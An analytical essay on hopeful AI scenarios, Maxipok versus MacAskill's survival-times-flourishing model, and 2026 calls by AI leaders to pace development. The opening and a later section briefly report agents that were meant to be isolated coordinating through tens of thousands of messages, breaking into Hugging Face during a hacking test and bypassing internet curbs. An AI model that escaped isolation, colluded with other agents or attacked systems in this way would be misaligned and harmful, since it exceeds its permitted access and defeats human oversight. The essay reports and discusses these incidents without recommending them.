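Tool AI's assumption that developers might choose tools over agents now looks much harder to satisfy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for those ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

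These events make a Tool AI future less likely, but they also give people more reason to want it. Companies that are alarmed enough can hold agents back. After another incident in September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). But that was a temporary pause at one company, and a Tool AI future would require all companies to hold agents back for good. Developers would now have to give up agents they already rely on, rather than just refrain from building them.

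d/acc's goal of decentralisation is hard to reconcile with how AI is being developed. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) that the four companies planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77 per cent more than the year before. Anyone can still download many capable models, but few organisations can afford to match that spending. Some of the most useful defensive tools are also too dangerous to share freely. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. That may be a sensible precaution, but it lets one company decide who can use its best system to defend themselves.

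Petrini and Erkers describe what could happen if people made certain choices, so neither scenario has been refuted. A hopeful scenario that depends on a forecast is easier to refute. The essay *AI in 2035*, for example, argues that imminent AGI or superintelligence is very unlikely, then offers a humane alternative to stories of extinction and mass unemployment. If that forecast is wrong, people cannot bring about the scenario by making better choices.

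### Working forwards from trends

Writers of threat scenarios usually start from the present instead. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. *AI 2027* gives the team's best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI, based on trend extrapolations, expert feedback and wargames, in which people play governments and companies. Roughly, the team repeatedly asked what was most likely to happen next and wrote down the answer. In one ending, AI takes control from humans.

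*AI 2027* also has a second, more hopeful ending. In a footnote, the team says it was harder to write because they were "trying to get it to reach a good outcome" from a difficult starting point. They had switched from following the most likely path to looking for one that led to the outcome they wanted, which is what writers of hopeful scenarios do from the beginning.

In a well-made forward scenario, each step is the one its writers consider most likely, so a bad ending is a warning about where things are heading. A backward scenario can show at most that a path to the desired future exists, because its writer is free to choose the events that lead there even when others are more likely. The Future of Life Institute told contestants that their worlds did not have to be the most probable ones, and Petrini and Erkers designed each of theirs to be "plausible given specific conditions". If,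 for example, those conditions have a 20 per cent chance of being met, and the rest of the story then has a 30 per cent chance, the whole scenario has a 6 per cent chance.

Forward scenarios can mislead as well. The writer chooses which trends to extend and for how long, and a writer who already fears a disaster may choose trends that lead to it. Readers also tend to treat a best guess as a firm prediction. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

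Some organisations publish several futures together without presenting any of them as a goal or as the most likely outcome. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, did this in *Advanced AI possible futures*, drawing on scenario work by the oil company Shell, the research organisation RAND and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In one of its scenarios, businesses adopt AI slowly and private money for huge training facilities runs out. Investment in 2026 has gone the other way, but that matters less because the other scenarios cover different possibilities. The UK's Government Office for Science likewise tells officials in *AI Scenarios 2030* that the future may combine elements of all its scenarios. Such a set is useful for testing whether a policy would work in different circumstances, but less useful for working out how to reach a future someone has already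 chosen.

### Why a detailed path seems likelier than it is

Adding a step to a story can make it more convincing while making it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked one group of experts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group gave the higher estimate, although relations could break down in many ways that did not involve Poland. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

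Suppose a hopeful scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, though a reader who considers the steps one at a time may find nothing to object to. A complete timeline for the 2045 contest had at least 46 events. Even if each had a 95 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole timeline would have only about a 9 per cent chance.

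The scenario may still be worth keeping, because people may be able to reach the same future by another route. In the antibiotics example, governments that could not agree on an international fund might each promise to buy the new drugs themselves. If every one of the ten steps had a fallback that worked half the time, each step's chance of success would rise from 80 to 90 per cent, and the chance of completing all ten would rise from about 11 to about 35 per cent. Fallbacks therefore improve a hopeful plan far more than extra detail does, though they make the story longer and less tidy.

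Estimating the probability of each step also shows where help would matter most. If nine steps each have a 90 per cent chance and the tenth has only 20 per cent, the whole path has about an 8 per cent chance. Raising the weak step to 40 per cent doubles that, while making one of the strong steps certain raises it to less than 9 per cent.

Forecasters could supply such numbers. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had already combined scenarios with probabilities in an earlier workshop, also called AI Pathways but separate from Foresight's project. Forecasters would need to estimate how likely each milestone is given that the earlier ones have happened. A treaty, for example, might have a 30 per cent chance today but an 80 per cent chance after a serious accident.

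## Weighing a better future against a safer one

A donor or official with limited resources has to choose between making good futures better and preventing disasters. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for anyone who judges outcomes by total welfare and is neutral about risk. MacAskill and Assadi quote this line in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* and argue against the rule that grew out of it.

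Under that rule, Maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom wrote that it was at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", and that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if Dichotomy is false and plausible futures range smoothly from bad to good.

Maxipok supports only one kind of existential hope, the hope of making disasters much less likely. A reform that does this can be a eucatastrophe. But maxipok assigns no value to improving a future that already counts as OK, even if the change would turn a comfortable, mediocre future into a magnificent one.

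### Survival times flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill gives equal standing to making the future safer and making it better. He models expected value as *S* × *F*. *S* is the chance of Surviving, and he counts the future as worth roughly zero after extinction or permanent disempowerment. *F* is Flourishing, measured as a share of the best feasible future.

His example, which is close to his own views, uses the same figures as the earlier comparison under Dichotomy, with *S* at 80 per cent and *F* at 10 per cent. If the best feasible future is worth 100, perfect flourishing adds 72 and perfect safety adds 2, a ratio of 36 to 1. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk, because 0.8 × 12.5 and 1 × 10 both equal 10.

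The ratio of the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) divided by *F*(1 − *S*), so it depends heavily on the starting values. The first three rows of the table are MacAskill's. The other two apply his formula to the estimates of people who disagree with him about survival or flourishing.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
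| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Some people hold views like the one in the fourth row. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) was a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the future if we survive. One guest, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, thought that without one, misaligned superintelligence was about 90 per cent likely to wipe out the biosphere this century. The fifth row describes someone with an easygoing moral view, on which most surviving futures are already good. Even if they accept the model, neither has a reason based on scale to prefer flourishing.

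Whether existential hope lies in safety or flourishing also depends on the starting numbers. By Greaves's test, an event has to roughly double expected value to count as a eucatastrophe. With MacAskill's numbers, even perfect safety would raise expected value by only a quarter, so any eucatastrophe would have to come mainly from flourishing. With Colbourn's, raising the chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent would double expected value and so meet the test.

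MacAskill adds that the model probably overstates the value of work on survival. A world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than average to be badly coordinated or badly run, so its future is probably worse than average too. If *F* is 10 per cent overall but only 5 per cent in the worlds that safety work saves, removing all risk adds 1 instead of 2. He sees little reason to discount work on flourishing in the same way, since the worlds people manage to improve are not especially likely to die out.

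All these figures compare complete solutions, which no donor can buy. A donor needs to know how much the next million pounds would change each number. With MacAskill's figures, one percentage point of survival is worth 0.1 and one percentage point of flourishing is worth 0.8. Work on survival is therefore the better choice if a percentage point of survival costs less than an eighth as much as a percentage point of flourishing. Flourishing has more room for improvement, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because extra work may make little progress even on a very large problem.

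### What people already want to prevent

Effort usually goes further on a problem that few people are working on. MacAskill argues that flourishing is more neglected than survival, because most people care much more about avoiding disaster for themselves and their families than about the quality of the distant future. A failure to flourish is also harder to notice than a disaster.

He supported this with a calculation in Tremlett's symposium. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. Multiplied by the population, that implies Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. He did not expect governments to spend that much, but he thought people would show their underlying desire for safety as the dangers became obvious. By contrast, hardly anyone has even a latent interest in how people will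 use resources outside the solar system.

Christopher Clay, another participant, doubted that the official figure reflects what the public wants, since governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett thought the figure was meant for much smaller decisions and could not sensibly be applied to extinction. These objections seem right, and they weaken MacAskill's case that survival is less neglected than improving the future, because survival is also neglected if the trillion dollars is never spent.

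A neglected cause can also be harder to advance. OscarD, a participant, pointed out that more people will join an effort to prevent extinction than one to improve the far future, which makes prevention less neglected but easier. David Moss added that the preference might reverse for concrete proposals, because "promoting democracy" could appeal to more people than "reducing risk from AI", although his team's early research did not suggest this.

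Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, was more cynical. He described attempts to change humanity's long-run course as, roughly, long-term power grabs by people with a particular set of values. Powerful people already compete hard for power, so such attempts are hardly neglected. He suggested that the neglected opportunities are changes that would shift power only in the distant future, since few people compete for power that far ahead.

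### Whether anyone knows how to do it

MacAskill calls tractability, or how much progress more effort would produce, the strongest argument against his view. For that reason, he claims only that flourishing is "in the same ballpark" as survival and does not rank it higher.

In the symposium, he gave several reasons for optimism. When few people have worked on a problem, nobody knows enough to be confident that it is hopeless. Work on flourishing also covers many separate questions, and it would be surprising if all of them were intractable. He was moved most by the history of work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics. He had once been very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, when there were almost no organisations to join or fund, but there are now dozens.

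The growth in organisations shows that people can find ways to use money and staff in a speculative field, but it doesn't show how much those organisations have reduced the risk. Fields that grew are also easier to remember than fields that didn't, so this example may not be typical. The reasons for optimism justify spending something to find out how tractable flourishing is, as MacAskill also recommends, but they are much weaker grounds for giving it as much attention as survival.

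People who work on flourishing may also meet more resistance than people who work on preventing extinction, which few would deliberately oppose. MacAskill himself noted that what is best could require sacrifices from people who are alive or powerful today, giving them a reason to oppose it.

The difference is smaller if nobody knows how to increase survival either. One reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* replied that Maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. People disagree about whether to stop AI development or to press on before less careful developers build a badly aligned system. The wrong choice could make extinction more likely, so spending heavily to reduce risk does not guarantee that it will fall.

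### Splitting an action's impact in two

Many actions affect both survival and flourishing, and MacAskill and Assadi give a formula for separating the effects. They compare an action, *x*, with a baseline action, *b*, which means simply wasting the same time or money. *P*ₓ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone does *x*. *K*ₓ is the expected value of the future if they do *x* and no catastrophe happens. *P*_b and *K*_b are the same quantities for the baseline. The action's overall impact is then:

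Δ*EV*ₓ = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

If a catastrophe is worth zero, expected value is *P*ₓ*K*ₓ with the action and *P*_b*K*_b without it. The formula is the difference between these, rearranged by adding and subtracting *P*ₓ*K*_b. MacAskill and Assadi call its first part existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and its second part trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

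Suppose an international agreement on AI raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 82 per cent and the value of the future without catastrophe from 10 to 11. The agreement's existential impact is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and its trajectory impact is 0.82 × 1 = 0.82. The total is 1.02. Someone following Maxipok would ignore the trajectory impact, which is about four-fifths of that total.

For very large changes, the split between existential and trajectory impact depends on which factor is improved first in the calculation. If an action perfected both numbers, improving survival first would give an existential impact of 2 and a trajectory impact of 90, while improving flourishing first would give 20 and 72. Success at either aim makes the other more valuable. Improving flourishing, for example, would strengthen the case for work on safety, because survival is worth more if the future is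 good.

The formula also leaves out differences between catastrophes. One neglected aim that MacAskill mentioned in the symposium was getting a misaligned AI to produce a somewhat better future even if it killed everyone. This changes neither the chance of catastrophe nor the value of futures without one, so the formula gives it no value.

MacAskill and Assadi then use the formula to restate Maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most to the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in existential impact. They suggest "near-best" could mean 90 per cent of the maximum and "close to near-best" 88 per cent. To refute this version, they need only show that in some of these decisions a near-best action gets much of its value from its effect on trajectory.

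### Strong World Government

Existential and trajectory impact can also conflict. In MacAskill and Assadi's "Strong World Government", advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1 per cent to zero. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times.

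If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 1, then *P*_b is 0.99 and *K*_b is 1, while *P*ₓ is 1 and *K*ₓ is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04, from 0.99 to 0.95, yet someone following Maxipok would choose it.

The result depends on the danger being temporary. If the same 1 per cent risk came back every century and only the world government could remove it, humanity's chance of lasting six centuries without the government would be 0.99⁶, or about 94 per cent, which is less than the 95 per cent of value the government preserves. Since nearly all the value lies further in the future, the government would then be the better choice.

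The form of the 5 per cent loss also matters. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate a loss that is modest but certain. An actual world government might instead have a 95 per cent chance of ruling tolerably well and a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that leaves nothing of value. The expected loss is the same, but permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so *P*ₓ is only 0.95 and Maxipok correctly rules out the government.

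Maxipok gives the wrong answer in this example only when the loss is fairly certain, larger than 1 per cent and too small to count as a catastrophe. With Greaves's more lenient threshold, that means losses between 1 and 50 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi have used an invented example to show that such a case is possible, but how often Maxipok would give the wrong answer in practice depends on how many real decisions resemble it.

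### Whether anything except extinction lasts

If the world government collapsed after 300 years and left no trace, the 5 per cent loss would apply to only a tiny part of the future, and preventing extinction would matter far more. MacAskill and Assadi call the general version of this objection persistence scepticism, the view that the effects of dictatorships, world wars and changes in values all eventually fade and only extinction is permanent.

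MacAskill and Assadi first reply that this objection does not support Maxipok. A sceptic who thinks every dictatorship eventually fades should not count dictatorship as an existential catastrophe either. The objection supports a narrower rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. They add that this rule would not favour work on AI alignment, because AI systems that killed every human would carry on a civilisation of human origin.

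That last step is doubtful. Tremlett, who framed the symposium's question, counted a world with no humans and many unconscious AI systems as a clear case of extinction. A persistence sceptic who agrees has strong reason to work on alignment.

Their main reply is that lock-in could make other changes permanent as well. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and they describe two ways it could happen.

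AI could make institutions last by enforcing them. If people instruct an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to uphold a constitution, it could do so indefinitely. Human officials die and their successors reinterpret the rules, whereas an AGI can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and reload the original to check that its goals have not changed. A ruler could use such a system to preserve a regime, and AI systems could also set up lasting institutions of their own.

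The other is through space settlement. If the first settlers of each star system can hold it indefinitely, as in the divided future described earlier, their values and form of government may last as long as the settlers do. MacAskill and Assadi add that defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted.

Short-lived events could then have permanent effects by influencing a later lock-in. A dictator might seize power for only 10 years, use that time to find ways of ruling for another 20, and still be in charge when artificial general intelligence arrives. In the symposium, MacAskill compared this to billiards, since what people do today may matter mainly through the later events it sets off.

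One reader of the paper doubted that an AI with fixed values would keep behaving the same way, because it would continue to learn about the world. New evidence could change what it did to achieve its goals, and experience could change the concepts it used to understand them. Backups help only partly. An AI official that still had the exact wording of a rule about "persons" would have to decide whether the rule covered a kind of mind that did not exist when people wrote it, and a backup of the original AI would face the same question. Still, even if a regime's interpretation of its rules drifts, people may be unable to escape or improve it.

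Another guest, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, asked whether the whole case for better futures depends on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much.

Part of this disagreement may be about what "extinction" covers. The symposium's question was about the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. Moorhouse put the chance of that this century at much less than 1 per cent, because he counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life. MacAskill gave a 1 to 5 per cent chance of passing a point of no return, after which technologically capable life never evolves again. Colbourn's figure was much higher, partly because he doubted that the AI systems would count as life or matter morally. None of these figures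 is an estimate of *S*, which also falls when humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.

The effects of work on survival can wash out too. Ben Millwood argues on the forum that preventing extinction has a massive effect on the long-term future only if the risk is high now and will later become permanently very low. Otherwise, people only delay extinction. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to complete about 99 more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to 100. If this is instead the only dangerous century, and surviving it means humanity lasts a million more, removing the same 1 per cent risk adds 10,000 centuries on average.

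So people who give priority to survival also depend on something lasting. If they expect institutions to keep the risk low for millions of years, they already accept that institutions can endure, and they can't easily insist that bad ones always fade. They can avoid this problem by supposing that safety will come from settling so many star systems that no single disaster could reach them all, but that settlement is also MacAskill and Assadi's second route to lock-in.

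### Delaying lock-ins and improving them

In place of Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi propose avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that occur. They want people who take the long view to work on "grand challenges", which are events where decisions about them could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent.

Some proposals would delay irreversible decisions. Governments could agree to regulate AI or limit the computing power used for it, which would give people more time to deliberate before artificial general intelligence arrives. Major treaties, particularly those on digital rights and space, could include reauthorisation clauses, so that they lapse unless the parties renew them. Governments could also temporarily ban settling space or claiming resources there.

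Other proposals aim to improve decisions that can no longer be delayed. MacAskill and Assadi want power spread widely within any institution that governs artificial general intelligence, so that no country or company dominates. They want people to reflect on moral questions before these decisions are made, perhaps with help from AI, and they want humble and responsible people, rather than ideologues or would-be dictators, to design lasting institutions. Forethought's summary also lists work on the legal treatment of digital beings, on global coordination and on how governments hand over functions to AI.

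Much of this list would also appeal to someone who followed Maxipok. Limits on computing power give engineers more time to solve alignment, and keeping would-be dictators away from powerful AI reduces the risk of permanent tyranny. Only the proposals on the rights of digital beings and the division of space depend on rejecting Maxipok, at least where the likely losses fall short of catastrophe.

The threshold for a grand challenge is also low. On MacAskill's figures, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 80.08 per cent would be enough, as would raising flourishing from 10 to 10.01 per cent. Nobody could measure changes that small. The threshold is a reasonable way to bring neglected questions into the discussion, but it gives little help in ranking them.

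Even the cautious proposals have drawbacks. A reauthorisation clause lets people drop a bad treaty on digital rights, but it also gives opponents of a good one a regular opportunity to end it. The choice to include one depends on whether one expects later decision-makers to be wiser than the treaty's signatories.

### Judging a rule of thumb

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt, who helped coin "existential hope", objects to MacAskill and Assadi calling Maxipok false. He regards it as a heuristic, which will sometimes give the wrong answer, and thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules the same people might reasonably have followed. Similarly, someone who always wears a seat belt will not stop after hearing of a crash in which a seat belt trapped someone.

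Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi are attacking a stronger claim, that nearly everyone trying to do good impartially should take Maxipok as a guiding principle. He rejects that claim too, and has argued before that other heuristics may work better. He acknowledges that the full paper openly replaces Bostrom's principle with a more precise one, but doubts he would have accepted the precise version even when he broadly believed in Maxipok. He also proposed the weaker version of Dichotomy.

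His most practical complaint is that the paper shows only that some actions are better than those Maxipok recommends. Before giving up the rule, he would want guidelines for finding those actions, and an argument that people who looked for them would do more good on average than people who followed Maxipok. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi offer some useful suggestions but do not make that argument.

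This is largely fair. Bostrom's caveat makes a single counterexample much less damaging. But some people have treated reducing existential risk as the only thing that matters, and Cotton-Barratt agrees that Bostrom's writing partly encourages this. Strong World Government is a useful warning for them, but it doesn't give anyone else a good reason to stop asking first whether a plan makes catastrophe more likely.

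### Agreeing on what to avoid

A good rule must also be one that rivals can share. Another forum reader thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. The reader feared that moving away from Maxipok would lead towards "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which one group changes the world's course without everyone else's agreement. If each side tries to improve the permanent settlement according to its own values, its rivals have a reason to stop it.

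The objection has more force against some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals than others. A temporary ban on claiming star systems would only require governments to leave ownership undecided for now, which each may prefer to losing the race. Rivals could sign such a ban even if they hope for very different futures. Governments would find it harder to agree on who is humble and morally motivated enough to design a world institution, since each is likely to nominate its own people.

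*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends that humanity first end the period of acute existential risk, and make lasting decisions only once the time pressure has gone. This order would avoid much of this conflict. One commenter went further and argued that, because of the danger of lock-in, people who care about the long-term future must fight against bad outcomes and stop fighting for particular good ones.

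However, ending the acute danger may require a lasting decision. In Strong World Government, the institution that removes the threat of bioterrorism also determines how people will live afterwards. Governments that agreed only to avoid extinction would still have to decide who ran that institution, what it could forbid, and how anyone could later dissolve it.

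## Good futures as stated aims of AI companies and campaigners

The companies that build AI and the campaigners who want to restrain them promise fairly similar long-run futures, though rival governments may struggle to agree on one. Both groups expect AI to make people healthier and richer. They disagree about how quickly to build it, and each uses the promised benefits to argue for its own preferred pace.

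### Amodei's promise in 2024

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, describes a good future in unusual detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs in millions of copies. He asks what such AI could achieve in its first five to ten years if everything went right.

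His central prediction is that AI would let biology make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. A huge supply of AI biologists might therefore make them ten times as often. Experiments on cells and patients would still take time, so he doesn't predict a hundredfold gain. He expects this progress to end most cancer, cure most mental illness and perhaps extend the human lifespan to 150 years.

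He is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is 20 per cent annual growth in poor countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, that rate gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Coming close to China's level would therefore take the full ten years, and population growth would make it take longer.

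Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it would also help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He uses the good future to argue for speed, recommending an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, scales up AI quickly, and blocks or delays its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also recruit allies by offering supportive countries a share of AI's benefits, including the cures that are part of the good future he describes.

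If this works, he hopes democracies can turn their lead into a lasting advantage, which he calls an "eternal 1991". Someone who wants a viatopia might worry about this. Lasting dominance by one coalition is a form of lock-in even if all its members are democracies, because nobody outside it could easily correct its mistakes.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American race to build superintelligence. People usually justify such a race by assuming that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. A state that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has a reason to attack first, and hurried developers are more likely to lose control of what they build. The paper also argues that a race would undermine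 liberal democracy, which Amodei wants the coalition to protect.

Amodei also explains why he had previously said little about AI's benefits. He thinks market forces will deliver many of them, while people can do a lot to change the risks. He also worries that a company praising its own product looks like a propagandist. He wrote the essay because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people, who also need something to fight for. For health, then, he offers the picture mainly to encourage people, not to suggest that the benefits need extra help.

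### The same promise with a slower pace

By January 2026, Amodei was writing mostly about the dangers. Semafor summarised his 19,000-word essay from that month as a call for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

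The promise has hardly changed. He still expects abundance, faster growth and a renaissance of democracy, and thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. In 2024 he wrote that his list of medical advances might be complete in seven to twelve years if powerful AI came early, which gives the same dates. He now hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If his estimate doesn't already include that extra time, the cures would arrive between about 2032 and 2038.

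Amodei changed his mind about speed because AI has begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He fears that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for people to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, the value of a year's delay depends on how much people can learn during it, and they can learn far more from today's models.

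His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to doing regardless of what its competitors decide. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He still wants the lead he wanted in 2024. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he still supports restrictions on chip exports.

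*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. Amodei still rejects a pause, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He also argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers and governments behave, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

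Other company leaders said much less about the future they want. In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested slowing AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. After the September essay, he promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. These statements are about speed and oversight. They show that the leaders agree on a method, but not that they want the same future.

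### What the campaigners promise

Campaigners and companies sometimes agree. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is an open letter published in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In its first sentence, the signatories write that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but that this is not guaranteed. They argue that society may need more time, but that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

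The letter doesn't call for a slowdown yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this helped it attract so many signatures, because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on whether it was time for one or how great the danger was. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports how much the signatories differ. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. The letter's vague opening promise of a dramatically better future probably helped in the same way, since people could all want that while imagining very different futures.

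In its 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute promised a flourishing future with AI and asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), it accepted that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity but called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

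| Text | Good promised | By when | Condition | Action it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | A flourishing future with AI | No date | Confidence that the risks are manageable | A pause of at least six months |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Cures, long lives, less poverty, stronger democracy | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Developers control the risks; democracies stay ahead | A fast-moving coalition of democracies |
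| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Health and prosperity from AI tools | No date | Scientific consensus and public support | A ban until both exist |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | A dramatically better future | No date | The ability to buy time | Developing tools for a slowdown |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Cures, abundance, a democratic renaissance | 5–10 years for most cures | Safety work keeps up with capabilities | A coordinated slowdown, without a halt |

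Only Amodei gives dates. A date makes delay look harmful, because readers can count the people who will die before the cures arrive. Without a date, delaying the good future seems more acceptable. Neither choice is dishonest, but each inclines readers toward one side's conclusion before anyone has argued for it.

### What each side assumes about waiting

Advocates of speed assume that waiting has downsides, or that someone worse may take control first and prevent the good future. Advocates of delay assume that this future will still be possible later. The Future of Life Institute also assumes that tools can provide much of it in the meantime, as in Foresight's Tool AI scenario.

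In deciding whether to delay building powerful AI, the assumption that matters most is how likely a reckless rival is to get there first. Suppose building it now gives an 80 per cent chance of a good future, and waiting two years would raise that to 90 per cent. Waiting also adds a chance, *q*, that the rival gets there first and the good future is lost completely. Waiting is then better if 0.9 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 0.8, which requires *q* to be below about 11 per cent.

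That leaves out the people who die during the delay. If AI would prevent every death, as assumed earlier, 1.5 per cent of everyone alive would die because of a two-year delay. Counting this as a loss of 1.5 per cent of the value at stake lowers the limit on *q* only slightly, to about 10 per cent. The deaths would be a decisive reason not to wait only if waiting achieved very little.

The answer also depends heavily on how bad the rival's victory would be. If the future under the rival were half as good instead of worthless, and the deaths are again left out, waiting would be better as long as *q* was below about 22 per cent. Amodei can call AI-powered authoritarianism too terrible to contemplate and still favour a slowdown because he expects export controls to keep *q* low. A campaigner who wants a longer pause could agree with him on everything else but think rivals are further behind or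 more willing to stop.

Keeping rivals behind may make them less willing to cooperate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

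### Theories of victory

Trump didn't say what the winner would have won. Strategists use the term "theory of victory" for a description of the conditions that would count as victory and a plan for bringing them about. Convergence Analysis argues that people who work on AI governance should have one too, because they mostly list dangers to avoid, and it is often easier to work towards one good outcome than away from several bad ones. Chess beginners, for example, may find it easier to learn one reliable arrangement of pieces than to memorise every opening trap.

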